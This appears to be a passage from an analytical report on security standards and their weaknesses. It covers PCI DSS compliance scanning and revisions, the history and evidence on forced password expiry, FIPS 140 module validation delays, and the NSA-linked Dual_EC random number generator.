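The researchers next scanned 1,203 live websites that take card payments. To avoid disrupting the sites, they used only 17 of the checks. They found at least one flaw on 94% of the sites and at least one must-fix flaw on 86%. Banks require such sites to pass compliance scans, so the researchers assumed that these sites had passed, but they could not confirm this.

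The 86% figure also depends heavily on one check, which 63% of the sites failed because their pages loaded scripts from elsewhere without verifying that nobody had altered them. A criminal who changes such a script can steal card details as the customer types them, but the flaw was so common that many competent firms evidently did not regard it as a violation. The published counts imply that, without that check, between 43% and 66% of the sites still had a must-fix flaw, and even 43% is a bad result for a standard with quarterly scans. These sites included 169 that did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection and 59 with a database port open to the internet.

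When Rahaman and colleagues shared their results with the Council, it passed them to the companies that run its test sites. Scanning companies must pass tests on these sites to be approved. The Council said it regularly changes the tests to stop companies from gaming them, and warns or removes scanners after feedback from their customers. But customers who got an easy pass are unlikely to complain. Secretly ordering scans of a flawed shop, as the researchers did for $1,198, would provide better evidence.

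### Flaws that remain under perfect compliance

Better scanning would not help where the criteria themselves are weak. Stevens and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by assuming that an organisation did exactly what a standard required and nothing more. Six researchers split up the line-by-line reading of three American standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, version 3.2 of PCI DSS, and part of the rules for the electric grid. They kept only the problems that every reader agreed on, and rated each by how likely it was to cause harm and how bad the harm would be.

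| Standard | Controls | Issues | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS 3.2) | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

PCI DSS had about five issues per 100 controls, compared with 26 or 27 for the others. The comparison is crude because controls vary in size, but it suggests that the card companies wrote a tighter text than the two bodies backed by government authority.

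Most of the 46 issues with the standard were gaps in a procedure. For example, it required firms to fix weaknesses found in a penetration test but set no deadline and assigned no one to do it. It also relied on antivirus software, which often fails to stop malware. Under two provisions, assessors performed extra checks only if a firm had installed certain optional protections, so a firm could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not installing the protections.

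To test their judgement, the researchers showed 49 of the 148 issues to four compliance experts, who confirmed 36 from experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. Only one expert, from a member organisation of the Council, reviewed the PCI DSS issues, confirming 18 of 20 and calling the other two plausible. One person's experience is limited evidence of how common the problems are, but someone from a member organisation had little reason to exaggerate them.

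All four experts had seen auditors use compliance programmes as checklists, although the US standards agency NIST insists that they were never meant to be used that way. Such use is predictable when failing an item can bring a fine and doing more than the minimum brings no reward.

Reporting the flaws was difficult. None of the three standards had a permanent channel for reports, and the organisations that catalogue software vulnerabilities said they did not cover flaws in a document. The tax authority sent only automated replies to nine attempts to contact it over three months. A contributing author of the electric-grid standard promised to raise the findings at future working groups, but the next revision was years away.

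The Council's working group responded best, although it received the findings only because a member organisation passed them on. It told Stevens and colleagues that version 4 would cover a firm's whole network instead of only the part that holds card data, and that it was considering their comments on ambiguous wording. The published version 4 still lets a firm limit its assessment by isolating the part that holds card data, so the change must have been narrower than the researchers understood.

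### Whether compliance prevents breaches

The grocery chain Hannaford was certified on 28 February 2008, one day after it learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. Malicious software in every store was copying card data at the checkout. Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, two months before a breach that exposed 40 million cards. These cases show that certified firms can suffer breaches, but not how often they do.

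Russo told the House committee that the Council had never found a breached firm to be in full compliance at the time of the breach. Visa made the same claim, and it removed two processors, Heartland Payment Systems and RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant companies after their breaches. The claim may well be true, but it is almost no evidence of whether compliance works. An investigator who knows of a breach will search hundreds of controls for a gap, and usually nobody searches a firm without a breach as hard. If a firm met each of the 851 controls 99.9% of the time and lapses were independent, it would still have a 57% chance of failing at least one at any given moment.

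An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose certification has no effect, so 5% of 1,000 certified firms and 5% of 1,000 uncertified firms suffer a breach. Investigators then find a compliance gap at every breached firm and reclassify the firm as non-compliant.

| Group | Firms | Breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified beforehand | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Uncertified beforehand | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
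| Counted as compliant afterwards | 950 | 0 | 0% |
| Counted as non-compliant afterwards | 1,050 | 100 | 9.5% |

A useless certificate now appears to give perfect protection. A fair study would use each firm's compliance status as recorded before any breach, and compare firms of similar size, because large merchants face stricter audits and attract more attackers. It would also have to account for careful firms, which are more likely to comply and would probably suffer fewer breaches anyway. The banks and card brands are well placed to run such a study, since they receive the compliance reports and learn of the breaches.

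Without such a study, the best argument for the standard is its ban on storage, because thieves cannot steal data that a merchant has not kept. CardSystems would have lost much less if it had followed that rule. But the thieves' software at Hannaford copied card data as customers paid, so the ban would not have stopped it. Jones, a critic of the standard, thought that card data had become safer since its introduction but would probably have done so without it. That is a guess, though it seems a reasonable one.

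### Twenty years of revisions

Russo described a 24-month revision cycle, with bulletins about urgent threats in between. Version 1.1 came out when the Council was founded. Since then, apart from a minor correction in 2009, the main releases have been these:

| Version | Published | Previous version expired |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | October 2008 | December 2008 |
| 2.0 | October 2010 | December 2011 |
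| 3.0 | November 2013 | December 2014 |
| 3.1 | April 2015 | June 2015 |
| 3.2 | April 2016 | October 2016 |
| 3.2.1 | May 2018 | December 2018 |
| 4.0 | March 2022 | March 2024 |
| 4.0.1 | June 2024 | December 2024 |

Every version of the standard had an end date, so no merchant could rely on old criteria indefinitely. But major revisions have become less frequent. Three years separated versions 2.0 and 3.0, and more than eight separated 3.0 and 4.0. Many of the new requirements in version 4.0 did not become mandatory until 31 March 2025, three years after publication.

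The Council could revise its standard within months when it had to, but merchants took years to follow. In October 2014 researchers showed how to break an old method of encrypting web traffic. Six months later the Council published version 3.1, which required firms to stop using that method and its early successors by June 2016. Merchants protested that they could not replace their systems in time, and the Council moved the deadline to June 2018. In May 2019 Rahaman and colleagues found that 62% of the sites they scanned still supported one of those successors, TLS 1.0.

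The standard took even longer to address altered scripts explicitly. Version 4.0 added a requirement to control the scripts on payment pages and check their integrity. This requirement became mandatory almost six years after the researchers found unchecked scripts on 63% of sites.

Much of the first version has survived. The 12 requirements still cover the same subjects in nearly the same order, although some wording has changed, so that "firewalls" are now "network security controls". The rule that users must change their passwords every 90 days remains in a weaker form. Keeping the structure spared assessors and software companies from starting again, and there is no sign that the 12 headings did harm. The detailed controls under them caused more trouble because they named particular technologies that went out of date.

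### The customized approach

Version 4.0 tried to solve this by stating an objective for most requirements. A firm can follow the requirement as written (the "defined approach") or meet the objective by other means (the "customized approach"). For example, a firm that lets its servers run only approved programs might argue that this stops malware at least as well as the prescribed software. The Council added the customized approach because firms wanted to use new technologies that did not fit the traditional method, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach*.

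Earlier versions already allowed "compensating controls", but only for a firm that had a legitimate reason why it could not meet a requirement. Under the customized approach, a firm can choose another method simply because it prefers it, and can keep using it. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary, *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change*, notes that the ban on storing a card's secret data after the bank has authorised a payment is one of the rules that firms cannot customise.

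This moves PCI DSS closer to SOC 2's goal-based criteria. Firms can adopt better methods without waiting eight years for a new version, but an assessor they have hired must now decide whether an unfamiliar control is good enough. The Council bars assessors from judging controls they helped design, which removes only the most obvious conflict of interest.

The option also requires far more work than completing a checklist. The firm has to analyse the risk, then document, test and maintain its control. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* recommends it only for "risk-mature" organisations with staff dedicated to managing risk. The great majority of merchants cannot use it because they assess themselves by questionnaire.

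There is little evidence of how many firms use the customized approach. The PCI Security Standards Council designed the report form for version 4 so that assessors record where a firm has used a customized control, and the card brands and banks that receive these reports could count these cases. The Council's guidance gives no figures, but it describes the customized approach and compensating controls as "often misunderstood". This, together with the cost and restrictions, suggests that most firms still follow the prescribed controls.

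## Password expiry rules

PCI DSS required users to change their passwords every 90 days, and many other standards also required regular changes. People often complied by adding one to the number at the end of the old password. In 2010 researchers showed how easily an attacker who knows an old password can guess a later one. NIST advised against forced changes in 2017, but *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) found that 45% of the German firms surveyed still required them. NIST prohibited them in its guidelines in 2025.

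### What Bill Burr wrote

Appendix A of NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Special Publication 800-63), first published in June 2004, covers composition rules, which specify the kinds of character a password must contain, but it has no 90-day rule. The press usually blames the expiry rule on Bill Burr, a NIST manager who wrote the guideline's password advice. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) correctly says that Appendix A recommended a range of characters, but wrongly says that it also recommended a change every 90 days.

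Burr needed to estimate how hard passwords are to guess. The usual measure is entropy, counted in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker faces. Entropy is easy to calculate for random passwords. Eight characters drawn from the 94 on a keyboard can form 94⁸ passwords, which is about 52 bits. But people don't choose passwords at random, and NIST had little data on what they do choose because system administrators were reluctant to share it.

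NIST therefore drew on the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked people to guess the next letter in passages of English. NIST counted 4 bits for a password's first character and 2 for each of the next seven, so an eight-character password scored 18 bits. It added a "bonus" of 6 bits if the system required capitals and non-alphabetic characters, and up to 6 more if the system rejected common words.

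A bonus of 6 bits means that the composition rule makes an attacker's work 64 times harder, but nobody had measured this. NIST admitted that treating passwords like English text was "a big assumption" and told readers to use the figures only as a very rough rule of thumb. Many organisations adopted the rule even though NIST had also predicted that people would put the capital at the start and the punctuation at the end, or replace an "s" with "$".

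In 2017, after retiring, Burr told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong* reports that Burr had looked for empirical data, found none, and was under pressure to finish. He can hardly be blamed for making a guess under those conditions and labelling it as one. NIST's 13-year delay in replacing it was the greater failure.

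### The older origin of forced changes

Expiry rules go back at least to the *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* (Brand and Makey, 1985), which advised the US military to change passwords periodically. Brand and Makey reasoned that someone might steal a password without anyone noticing, and that the risk grows the longer the password is in use. They recommended that passwords last at most a year and left the exact limit to local managers.

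Brand and Makey also wanted the computer to generate the passwords. A machine-generated password is unrelated to the one before it, so a thief who has the old password can't use it to guess the new one. Organisations that later let people choose their own passwords kept the expiry rule, even though it depended on new passwords being unrelated to old ones.

The following month, the US National Bureau of Standards (later NIST) issued a federal standard, *Password Usage* (1985). Branstad and Gallegos soon recommended it to auditors in *Auditing Password Usage* as a guide for checking password controls, including how long passwords lasted, so expiry was an audit item almost from the beginning.

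Other agencies set shorter limits. The Department of Energy's *Password Guide* (1999) required a change at least every six months, and an undated US military control reproduced on the website STIG Viewer required one every 90 days. Gerlitz and colleagues explain that many people considered 90 days a reasonable compromise, too short for an attacker to try every possible password but long enough for users to tolerate.

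NIST's 2004 appendix mentions expiry only in worked examples. In one, users change their passwords every two years, and the system locks an account for 24 hours after six wrong guesses. An attacker gets 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses during the password's life, far below the limit of about 65,000 that NIST had calculated. At that rate the password could have stayed in use for almost 30 years. The example does not support a 90-day rule, though it covers only guessing at the login page and not theft, which was the military's concern.

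### Guessing the next password

For a quarter of a century nobody measured whether expiry kept out a thief who already had a password. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large-scale study to do so. The University of North Carolina supplied 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, with four to 15 successive passwords per account. It had required users to change their passwords every three months and to include a letter, a digit and a special character.

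The researchers first spent months cracking as many of the passwords as they could. This left them with 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password the user had later replaced. They then wrote a program that took an old password and tried small edits to it, such as changing a 1 to a 2, capitalising a letter or moving the digits to the front. They used four-fifths of the accounts to train the program on which edits to try first, and tested it on the rest.

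The program tried combinations of up to three edits from a set of 534 and found the later password for 41% of the accounts, in under three seconds each on average. That speed assumes an offline attack, in which nothing limits the number of guesses. Most login pages lock an account after a few wrong guesses, so the researchers also tested only the 50 most productive edits, one at a time. This broke 17% of the accounts, in an average of just over four guesses.

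Schneier, in *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*, quotes examples from Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission. A user whose password was "tarheels#1" might change it to "tArheels#1" and then to "taRheels#1". Starting with a strong password did not solve the problem, since the program still broke 40% of the fifth of accounts with the highest estimated entropy.

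These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers could test only accounts where they had already cracked a password, and those accounts probably had weaker passwords. But even if the program had failed on all the other accounts, it would have broken 31% of the total. The data come from one university, though its rules were typical of the time.

Most accounts survived the attack, so the study does not show that expiry is useless. Expiry may still lock out an unskilled thief who tries only the exact password from an old leak. But Gerlitz and colleagues cite a study by the security company Agari in which thieves used half of the stolen logins within 12 hours. A rule that takes effect up to 90 days later does little against thieves who act that quickly.

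### The official reversals

In 2009 NIST posted a draft *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* for comment, but it never finished the guide and retired it in April 2016. By then it was rewriting SP 800-63, and in the June 2017 version it said organisations should not force regular password changes without a sign that someone had compromised the password. According to Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog, the rewrite largely followed British guidance from 2015.

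According to Slashdot's *Should Companies Abandon Their Password Expiration Policies?*, Microsoft removed password expiry from its recommended security settings for Windows 10 in 2019. Official advice was still split. *On Password Expiration* (m33x, 2019), published that May to press the German authorities to act, listed NIST, its British counterpart and academic researchers as opponents of expiry, and PCI DSS and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as supporters.

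The German office changed its position at the start of 2020. It had previously said that passwords should be changed "at appropriate intervals". It now said that firms should avoid changing passwords only because time had passed, but it required them to have a way of detecting compromised passwords. Firms that could not detect them were to consider keeping regular changes.

The fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) has stricter wording: "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically." Verifiers and CSPs (credential service providers) are the organisations that run the login system. NIST uses "shall not" for prohibitions and "should not" where it allows exceptions. The revision took almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. NIST has also stopped estimating the entropy of passwords that people choose, and now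 relies mainly on length. The guidelines don't bind a private company unless a contract or another standard refers to them.

### What websites and firms did

Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022), in *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, tried to create accounts on 120 of the most popular websites. Only 13% of the sites followed all the relevant advice. About 45% still required particular types of characters, and 75% failed to block the most common passwords, such as "abc123456". Many sites had therefore kept the old character rules, which annoy users, but ignored the old advice to reject obvious passwords, although NIST had credited both with the same 6 bits of entropy in 2004. A larger study from 2023, *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, found that 42% of sites still followed older guidelines.

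Both of these studies looked at the rules for creating a password, not at expiry. The best evidence on expiry comes from a survey in Germany just before the official advice changed. For *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number*, Gerlitz, Häring and Smith (2021) collected 64 company policies in 2019, and at most seven of them were identical. The most common combination was eight characters, three kinds of character and a change every 90 days.

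The later surveys by Gerlitz and colleagues recruited firms in the same way, through the Federal Office's newsletter.

| | Autumn 2019 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the comparison | 54 | 80 |
| Mentioned expiry when describing their policy | 72% | 35% |
| Required a change every 90 days | 33% | 6% |
| Stated that they had no expiry | 2% | 23% |
| Confirmed expiry, including when asked directly | Not asked | 45% |

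The change over time is best measured from 72% to 35%, because both figures come from the same question. The 45% figure is probably more accurate for 2023, since some firms forgot to mention expiry until the researchers asked. The samples are small and contain different firms each year. Readers of a government security newsletter are also likely to be better informed than most, so expiry may well have been more common elsewhere. Even among these readers, a quarter did not know about the new advice eight months after the office published it.

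### Who still wanted the rule

In 2023, 36 participants explained why their firms still had expiry.

| Main reason | Participants |
|---|---|
| It improves security | 17 |
| Official requirements | 5 |
| The chief executive or internal policy | 4 |
| No alternative safeguard in place | 4 |
| Customers' requirements | 3 |
| It is best practice or officially recommended | 2 |
| The firm is already removing it | 1 |

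A third of them kept the rule because a superior, a customer or an authority demanded it. One firm's management insisted on it against the security department's advice. The participant whose firm was abandoning expiry explained the delay by saying, "The auditor still has to be convinced."

PCI DSS was among the requirements participants named. The card companies' Council published version 3.2.1 in May 2018, 11 months after NIST's reversal, and kept the 90-day rule. A merchant that followed NIST's advice therefore broke a rule its bank enforced. The Council did not offer a general alternative until version 4.0 in March 2022. The 90-day change now applies only where a password is the sole means of logging in, and even there a firm may instead continuously analyse the security of its accounts and restrict access when something looks wrong.

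That alternative takes firms and auditors more work than a 90-day expiry setting. Of the 66 participants who told Gerlitz and colleagues how they looked for compromised accounts, 25 had no technical checks, mostly because they lacked time, money or staff, or found the tools too complicated.

An insurer that asks applicants whether their passwords expire would have the same effect as an auditor with an old checklist, because a firm would have to keep the rule or explain its absence to the company that sets its premium. However, insurance was not one of the main reasons the German firms gave, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the influence of PCI DSS and auditors.

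### Forty years of the rule

| Date | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 1985 | First guidance | US military guideline recommends changing machine-generated passwords at least yearly |
| 1999 | Guidance spreads | US Energy Department requires a change every six months |
| June 2004 | Guidance spreads | NIST publishes its estimates for composition rules |
| October 2010 | Contrary evidence | Zhang and colleagues break 41% of later passwords |
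| June 2017 | Official reversal | NIST advises against forced changes |
| Autumn 2019 | Practice | 72% of surveyed German firms mention expiry |
| Early 2020 | Official reversal | Germany's Federal Office changes its advice |
| March 2022 | Partial reversal | PCI DSS 4.0 offers an alternative to the 90-day change |
| January 2023 | Practice | 35% of surveyed German firms mention expiry, and 45% have it |
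| July 2025 | Official reversal | NIST prohibits forced changes in its guidelines |

This is strong evidence of lock-in. Users disliked the rule, good evidence against it had been public since 2010, and turning it off means changing one setting. A firm that dropped expiry on its own would have lost little of the benefit of doing what others did, unlike the lone buyer in the switching example. It risked a failed audit or an awkward conversation with a customer. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the rule was at worst an unlucky choice before 2010, and it later became a remediable error for firms that kept it only because somebody else insisted.

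Not all of the delay was due to lock-in, though. Nearly half of the participants who gave a reason thought that expiry made them safer. They may be wrong, but a firm that keeps a rule because it believes in it is not locked in. Some of that belief presumably comes from the decades in which expiry counted as good practice in standards and audits. For others, the switch was expensive because the German advice was to replace a free setting with a detection system. One firm still used expiry to make up for software that limited passwords to eight characters.

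Security practice also changes slowly when no standard requires the old way. Gerlitz and colleagues compare expiry with encrypted web connections, which about a third of the pages that Firefox users visited supported in 2015. By 2022 nearly 80% of web servers did, helped by a new service that gave site owners the necessary certificates for free. By comparison, German firms were not slow to respond to their own government's advice, since the share mentioning expiry halved within about three years.

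The standards bodies took much longer. After the North Carolina study, NIST took almost seven years to change its advice, the German office took more than nine, and the PCI Council took more than 11 to offer an alternative. In late 2019, after NIST's reversal, only one of the 54 German firms stated that it had no expiry rule, but many dropped the rule once the German office did. Microsoft's decision may have helped too, and the two effects can't be separated without a comparison group. Still, the timing suggests that many firms were waiting for their own authority to act, and that an earlier revision would have spared their employees years of pointless password changes.

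## FIPS 140 and the Dual_EC random number generator

NIST also decides which encryption products the US government may buy. FIPS 140 is the federal standard for these products, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, issues the certificates. The program's testing is stricter than a SOC 2 audit or a payment card scan, but certified products are slow to receive fixes. For years NIST also approved Dual_EC, a random number generator from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA could probably predict its output.

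### How validation works

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts or signs data and handles the keys. It can be a software library, a chip or a whole device. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to the CMVP. Government reviewers then question the laboratory until they are satisfied. The vendor chooses and pays the tester, as with SOC 2, but here a public office checks the work before issuing a certificate.

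Much of the testing checks how the module behaves. The laboratory gives the module's algorithms known inputs and compares the outputs with the correct answers. The module must also test itself when it starts and be able to erase its keys. The standard has four levels, and from level 2 upwards the hardware must reveal, resist or respond to tampering. A typical software certificate, listed in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), covers a library for the Go programming language at level 1. It runs until November 2031 and applies only when the library operates in its approved mode.

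Federal agencies have little choice but to use validated modules. According to an archived version of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, NIST regards unvalidated cryptography as "providing no protection" and treats the data as unencrypted. Companies that handle data for agencies usually have to use validated modules too.

### One certificate, one version

A certificate applies to a specific module, firmware version and configuration (808bits, *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it*, 2026). This narrow scope is justified because one changed line can break an encryption library, and the laboratory has tested only the code it was given.

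If a researcher finds a flaw in a validated module and the vendor fixes it within a week, the certificate does not cover the fixed version. Customers can either install the safer but uncertified code or keep using the flawed version until the fix is approved. The CMVP has shorter procedures for some changes, including fixes for published vulnerabilities, but the vendor still has to go back to a laboratory and wait for approval.

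Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, assembled the public validation records into a dataset. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, on his website Unmitigated Risk, reports that 324 of 415 modules (78%) had no recorded update since their first validation. All of these validations were recent, so some modules had had little time to need an update, and the records don't show how many contained a known flaw. But Peter Hesse, a reader of the article, plausibly suggested that vendors leave old code alone because "the rules punish them for fixing it". A new validation can be expensive and take a year or more.

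New protections also reach validated modules late. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added methods designed to withstand quantum computers in April 2025. It received a certificate covering them about 19 months later, in November 2026, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). That December, only 23 of the 854 module records in Hurst's dataset covered either of the two main new methods. Browsers were already using one of them, so anyone with an up-to-date browser could have this protection before an agency that had to use validated modules.

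Even after the certificate is issued, the agency may have to wait for its supplier, because some vendors build the encryption library into their own program, and updating the server's copy doesn't update theirs. By contrast, an AI agent's AIUC-1 certificate can stay valid for almost three months after a change of model before an outside test.

The certificate also covers nothing outside the module's boundary. Researchers at the security company Binarly found flaws in U-Boot, software that starts many devices and sometimes checks that their firmware is genuine. The flaws were in the surrounding code that reads files, while the encryption itself was sound. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, in which Hurst discloses advising Binarly, reports that several validated modules rely on versions of U-Boot. The records usually don't show whether the vendor has fixed these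 flaws.

### Three versions in 25 years

NIST has issued three versions of the standard, and each old version outlived its replacement by years.

| Standard | Issued | New applications ended | Last certificates left the active list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-1 | January 1994 | May 2002 | February 2017 |
| FIPS 140-2 | May 2001 | April 2022 | September 2026 |
| FIPS 140-3 | March 2019 | Still open | Not yet set |

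Certificates originally had no expiry date. In February 2017, NIST introduced a five-year limit and retired every remaining FIPS 140-1 certificate, almost 16 years after issuing the replacement standard. Until then, an agency could buy a product based on a test from the 1990s.

NIST began work on FIPS 140-3 in 2005 and published drafts in 2007 and 2009, but finished neither. In 2019 it instead adopted ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard from 2012, so the new criteria were already seven years old (Federal Register, 2019). NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* notes few major changes to the technical requirements, although laboratories and reviewers had to learn new procedures. One improvement is that NIST can now change or add requirements through supplementary documents, without replacing the whole standard.

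The queue for validation is an old problem. In November 2013, Mark Minnoch, who worked for a testing laboratory, put the wait for CMVP review at eight months. The move to FIPS 140-3 made the problem worse because the same small staff had to prepare for the new standard while still reviewing FIPS 140-2 reports. The CMVP accepted its first FIPS 140-3 applications in September 2020. To ease the backlog, it later offered interim certificates, which NIST limited to two years instead of the usual five. In May 2024 it announced that no module would have to go through this interim process, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors with validation.

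Lawlor (2025), speaking for another testing laboratory, counted 236 modules on the CMVP's list in September 2025, about 15 reviewers, and seven certificates issued in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years. Lawlor judged that the interim certificates had not shortened the wait much. The CMVP promised to review simpler modules faster and clear the queue by mid-2026. It sped up, but NIST's *Modules In Process List* still had 181 entries on 30 November 2026.

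Laboratories are responsible for some of the delay. The CMVP can't start a review until the laboratory has paid a fee, and many modules are on the list because the laboratory has questions to answer. One SK hynix storage drive had been pending for almost 16 months. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel module spent at least 341 days on the list, including 250 waiting for a reviewer to begin.

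NIST is trying to automate more of the validation process. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe its project with laboratories and vendors to make validation faster and more efficient. Automation should help more with tests that have a right answer than with disputes about whether a vendor's documents are adequate.

### The retirement of September 2026

The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to NIST's historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). NIST had announced the date years in advance and kept to it despite the backlog. Agencies may continue to use historical modules in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones.

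The deadline left some cloud providers without a good option. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, described three choices for those whose new module was still awaiting certification, but would not recommend one. A provider could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, which might mean rebuilding part of its service. It could also keep the old module, or install the new one before it was certified, and record whichever it used as an open vulnerability.

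Under this advice, a provider had to report a vulnerability whether it ran the older code or the newer code, regardless of which was safer. The advice was reasonable for tracking paperwork but a poor guide to security. A provider that wanted to satisfy its auditor might well have kept the older code, because it had at least been certified in the past.

The retirement still did some good. Without a fixed date, vendors would have had less reason to pay for new tests, and the FIPS 140-1 certificates show how long old approvals can last otherwise. FedRAMP counted 614 full FIPS 140-3 certifications in July, with 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratories. (The review figure may be too high or include other cases, because sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, which copies NIST's list daily, shows about 200 in August.)

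### What the certificate databases show

The best numbers on flaws in certified products come from a related international scheme, the Common Criteria. Under it, laboratories evaluate products such as operating systems and smart cards, and national bodies certify them. For *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues wrote software to process the documents behind 5,356 of these certificates and match the products with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities.

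Of 1,631 active certificates, 88 (about 5%) had at least one matching vulnerability, as did 274 of 3,725 archived ones (about 7%). These are minimum figures, because the matching was deliberately cautious and smart card makers rarely report flaws to the database it used. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, so the evaluators may have had no way of knowing about them. The other 41% were already public when the product was certified.

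One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to tell users to keep it switched off. Several updates dismissed a flaw as outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasons in a document that outsiders could not see. The scope can also favour the vendor by excluding likely threats, as when the evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that nobody hostile could connect to its network.

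Products that underwent stricter evaluation tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The correlation between a product's overall assurance level and the average severity of its vulnerabilities was −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Six of the nine detailed requirements examined, including those for test coverage and independent testing, had similar correlations. However, the number of vulnerabilities hardly changed with the assurance level. The correlations also don't show that stricter evaluation made vulnerabilities less severe, because vendors that pay for demanding evaluations may write better code anyway.

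Nobody has comparable figures for FIPS 140, partly because of its version rule. *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates* (Janovsky, 2024) gives the example of a security chip with a known flaw. A chip with the same name had a FIPS certificate, but for different firmware, so matching by name would have wrongly linked the flaw to that certificate. Janovsky asked NIST and vendors to give every module a reliable identifier that software can read.

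### How Dual_EC worked

Encryption keys come from random numbers. Computers produce most of these numbers with a generator that starts from a secret internal state, outputs a number, changes the state and repeats. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, and so every later key, without breaking the encryption.

Dual_EC used two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It combined the state with Q to get the output and with P to get the next state. The danger is that P and Q may have a relationship known only to the person who chose them.

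Ordinary arithmetic can show the trick if we keep only remainders after dividing by 23 and set P to 8 and Q to 5. If the state is 3, the output is 10, the remainder of 5³ = 125. The next state is 6, the remainder of 8³ = 512. An attacker who knows that P is the sixth power of Q, because 5⁶ leaves a remainder of 8, can raise the output 10 to the sixth power. The result, 1,000,000, leaves a remainder of 6, which is the next secret state.

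With numbers this small, anybody can find the six by trial and error. At the size Dual_EC used, no known computer could, but whoever created the constants could have picked the relationship first and kept it. Dual_EC also removed 16 bits from each output before releasing it, so the attacker had to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes an ordinary computer very little time.

A designer can prove that no such secret exists by deriving the constants from something public, such as a scrambled version of a published phrase. The standard contained no such proof for Q.

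### Ten years of warnings

NIST developed its random number standard with an American banking standards committee, and the NSA contributed Dual_EC. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, a contractor involved in the work, replied that Q was like a public key with a random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q another way and did not want this discussed publicly. The emails, released years later under freedom of information law, show that NIST had a written hint of the problem two years before publication.

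In January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the cryptography company Certicom filed a patent application that described the back door in Dual_EC and ways to prevent it. In early 2006, academic cryptographers showed that the generator's outputs were slightly biased. Dual_EC was also far slower than the three other generators in the draft. NIST published all four in June 2006 as Special Publication 800-90.

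In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave the public warning in a short talk at the CRYPTO conference, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They had chosen their own constants with a known relationship and recovered the generator's state from just 32 bytes of output. They accused no one, because they could not tell whether the NSA knew the relationship for the official constants. Their suggested remedies included generating new constants for each use. That November, Bruce Schneier advised people not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances.

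NIST still listed Dual_EC as an approved generator in the January 2012 revision of SP 800-90A, more than four years after the 2007 talk on its possible back door. RSA Security had made it the default in its BSAFE library, although many cryptographers had assumed that nobody would choose a generator so slow and suspicious. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

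On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Times reported that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards and had eventually become the sole editor of the standard that contained Dual_EC. NIST advised against using Dual_EC within days. It dropped the generator from a new draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015. The formal withdrawal came almost eight years after the warning, and NIST acted only after the news stories appeared.

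Nobody outside the NSA has shown that it kept the secret relationship. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual_EC once researchers found the potential for a back door, and called its failure to do so regrettable. But the NSA would have lost nothing by generating Q in a way that anyone could check, and it refused. That refusal and the leaked documents together make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

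This is a stronger form of standards capture than anything the card companies did. The NSA's job includes both protecting American communications and reading other people's, and here it seems to have put the second first. It succeeded without outvoting anybody because NIST had few cryptographers and was required by law to consult the NSA, whose staff knew more about the subject than almost anyone else involved.

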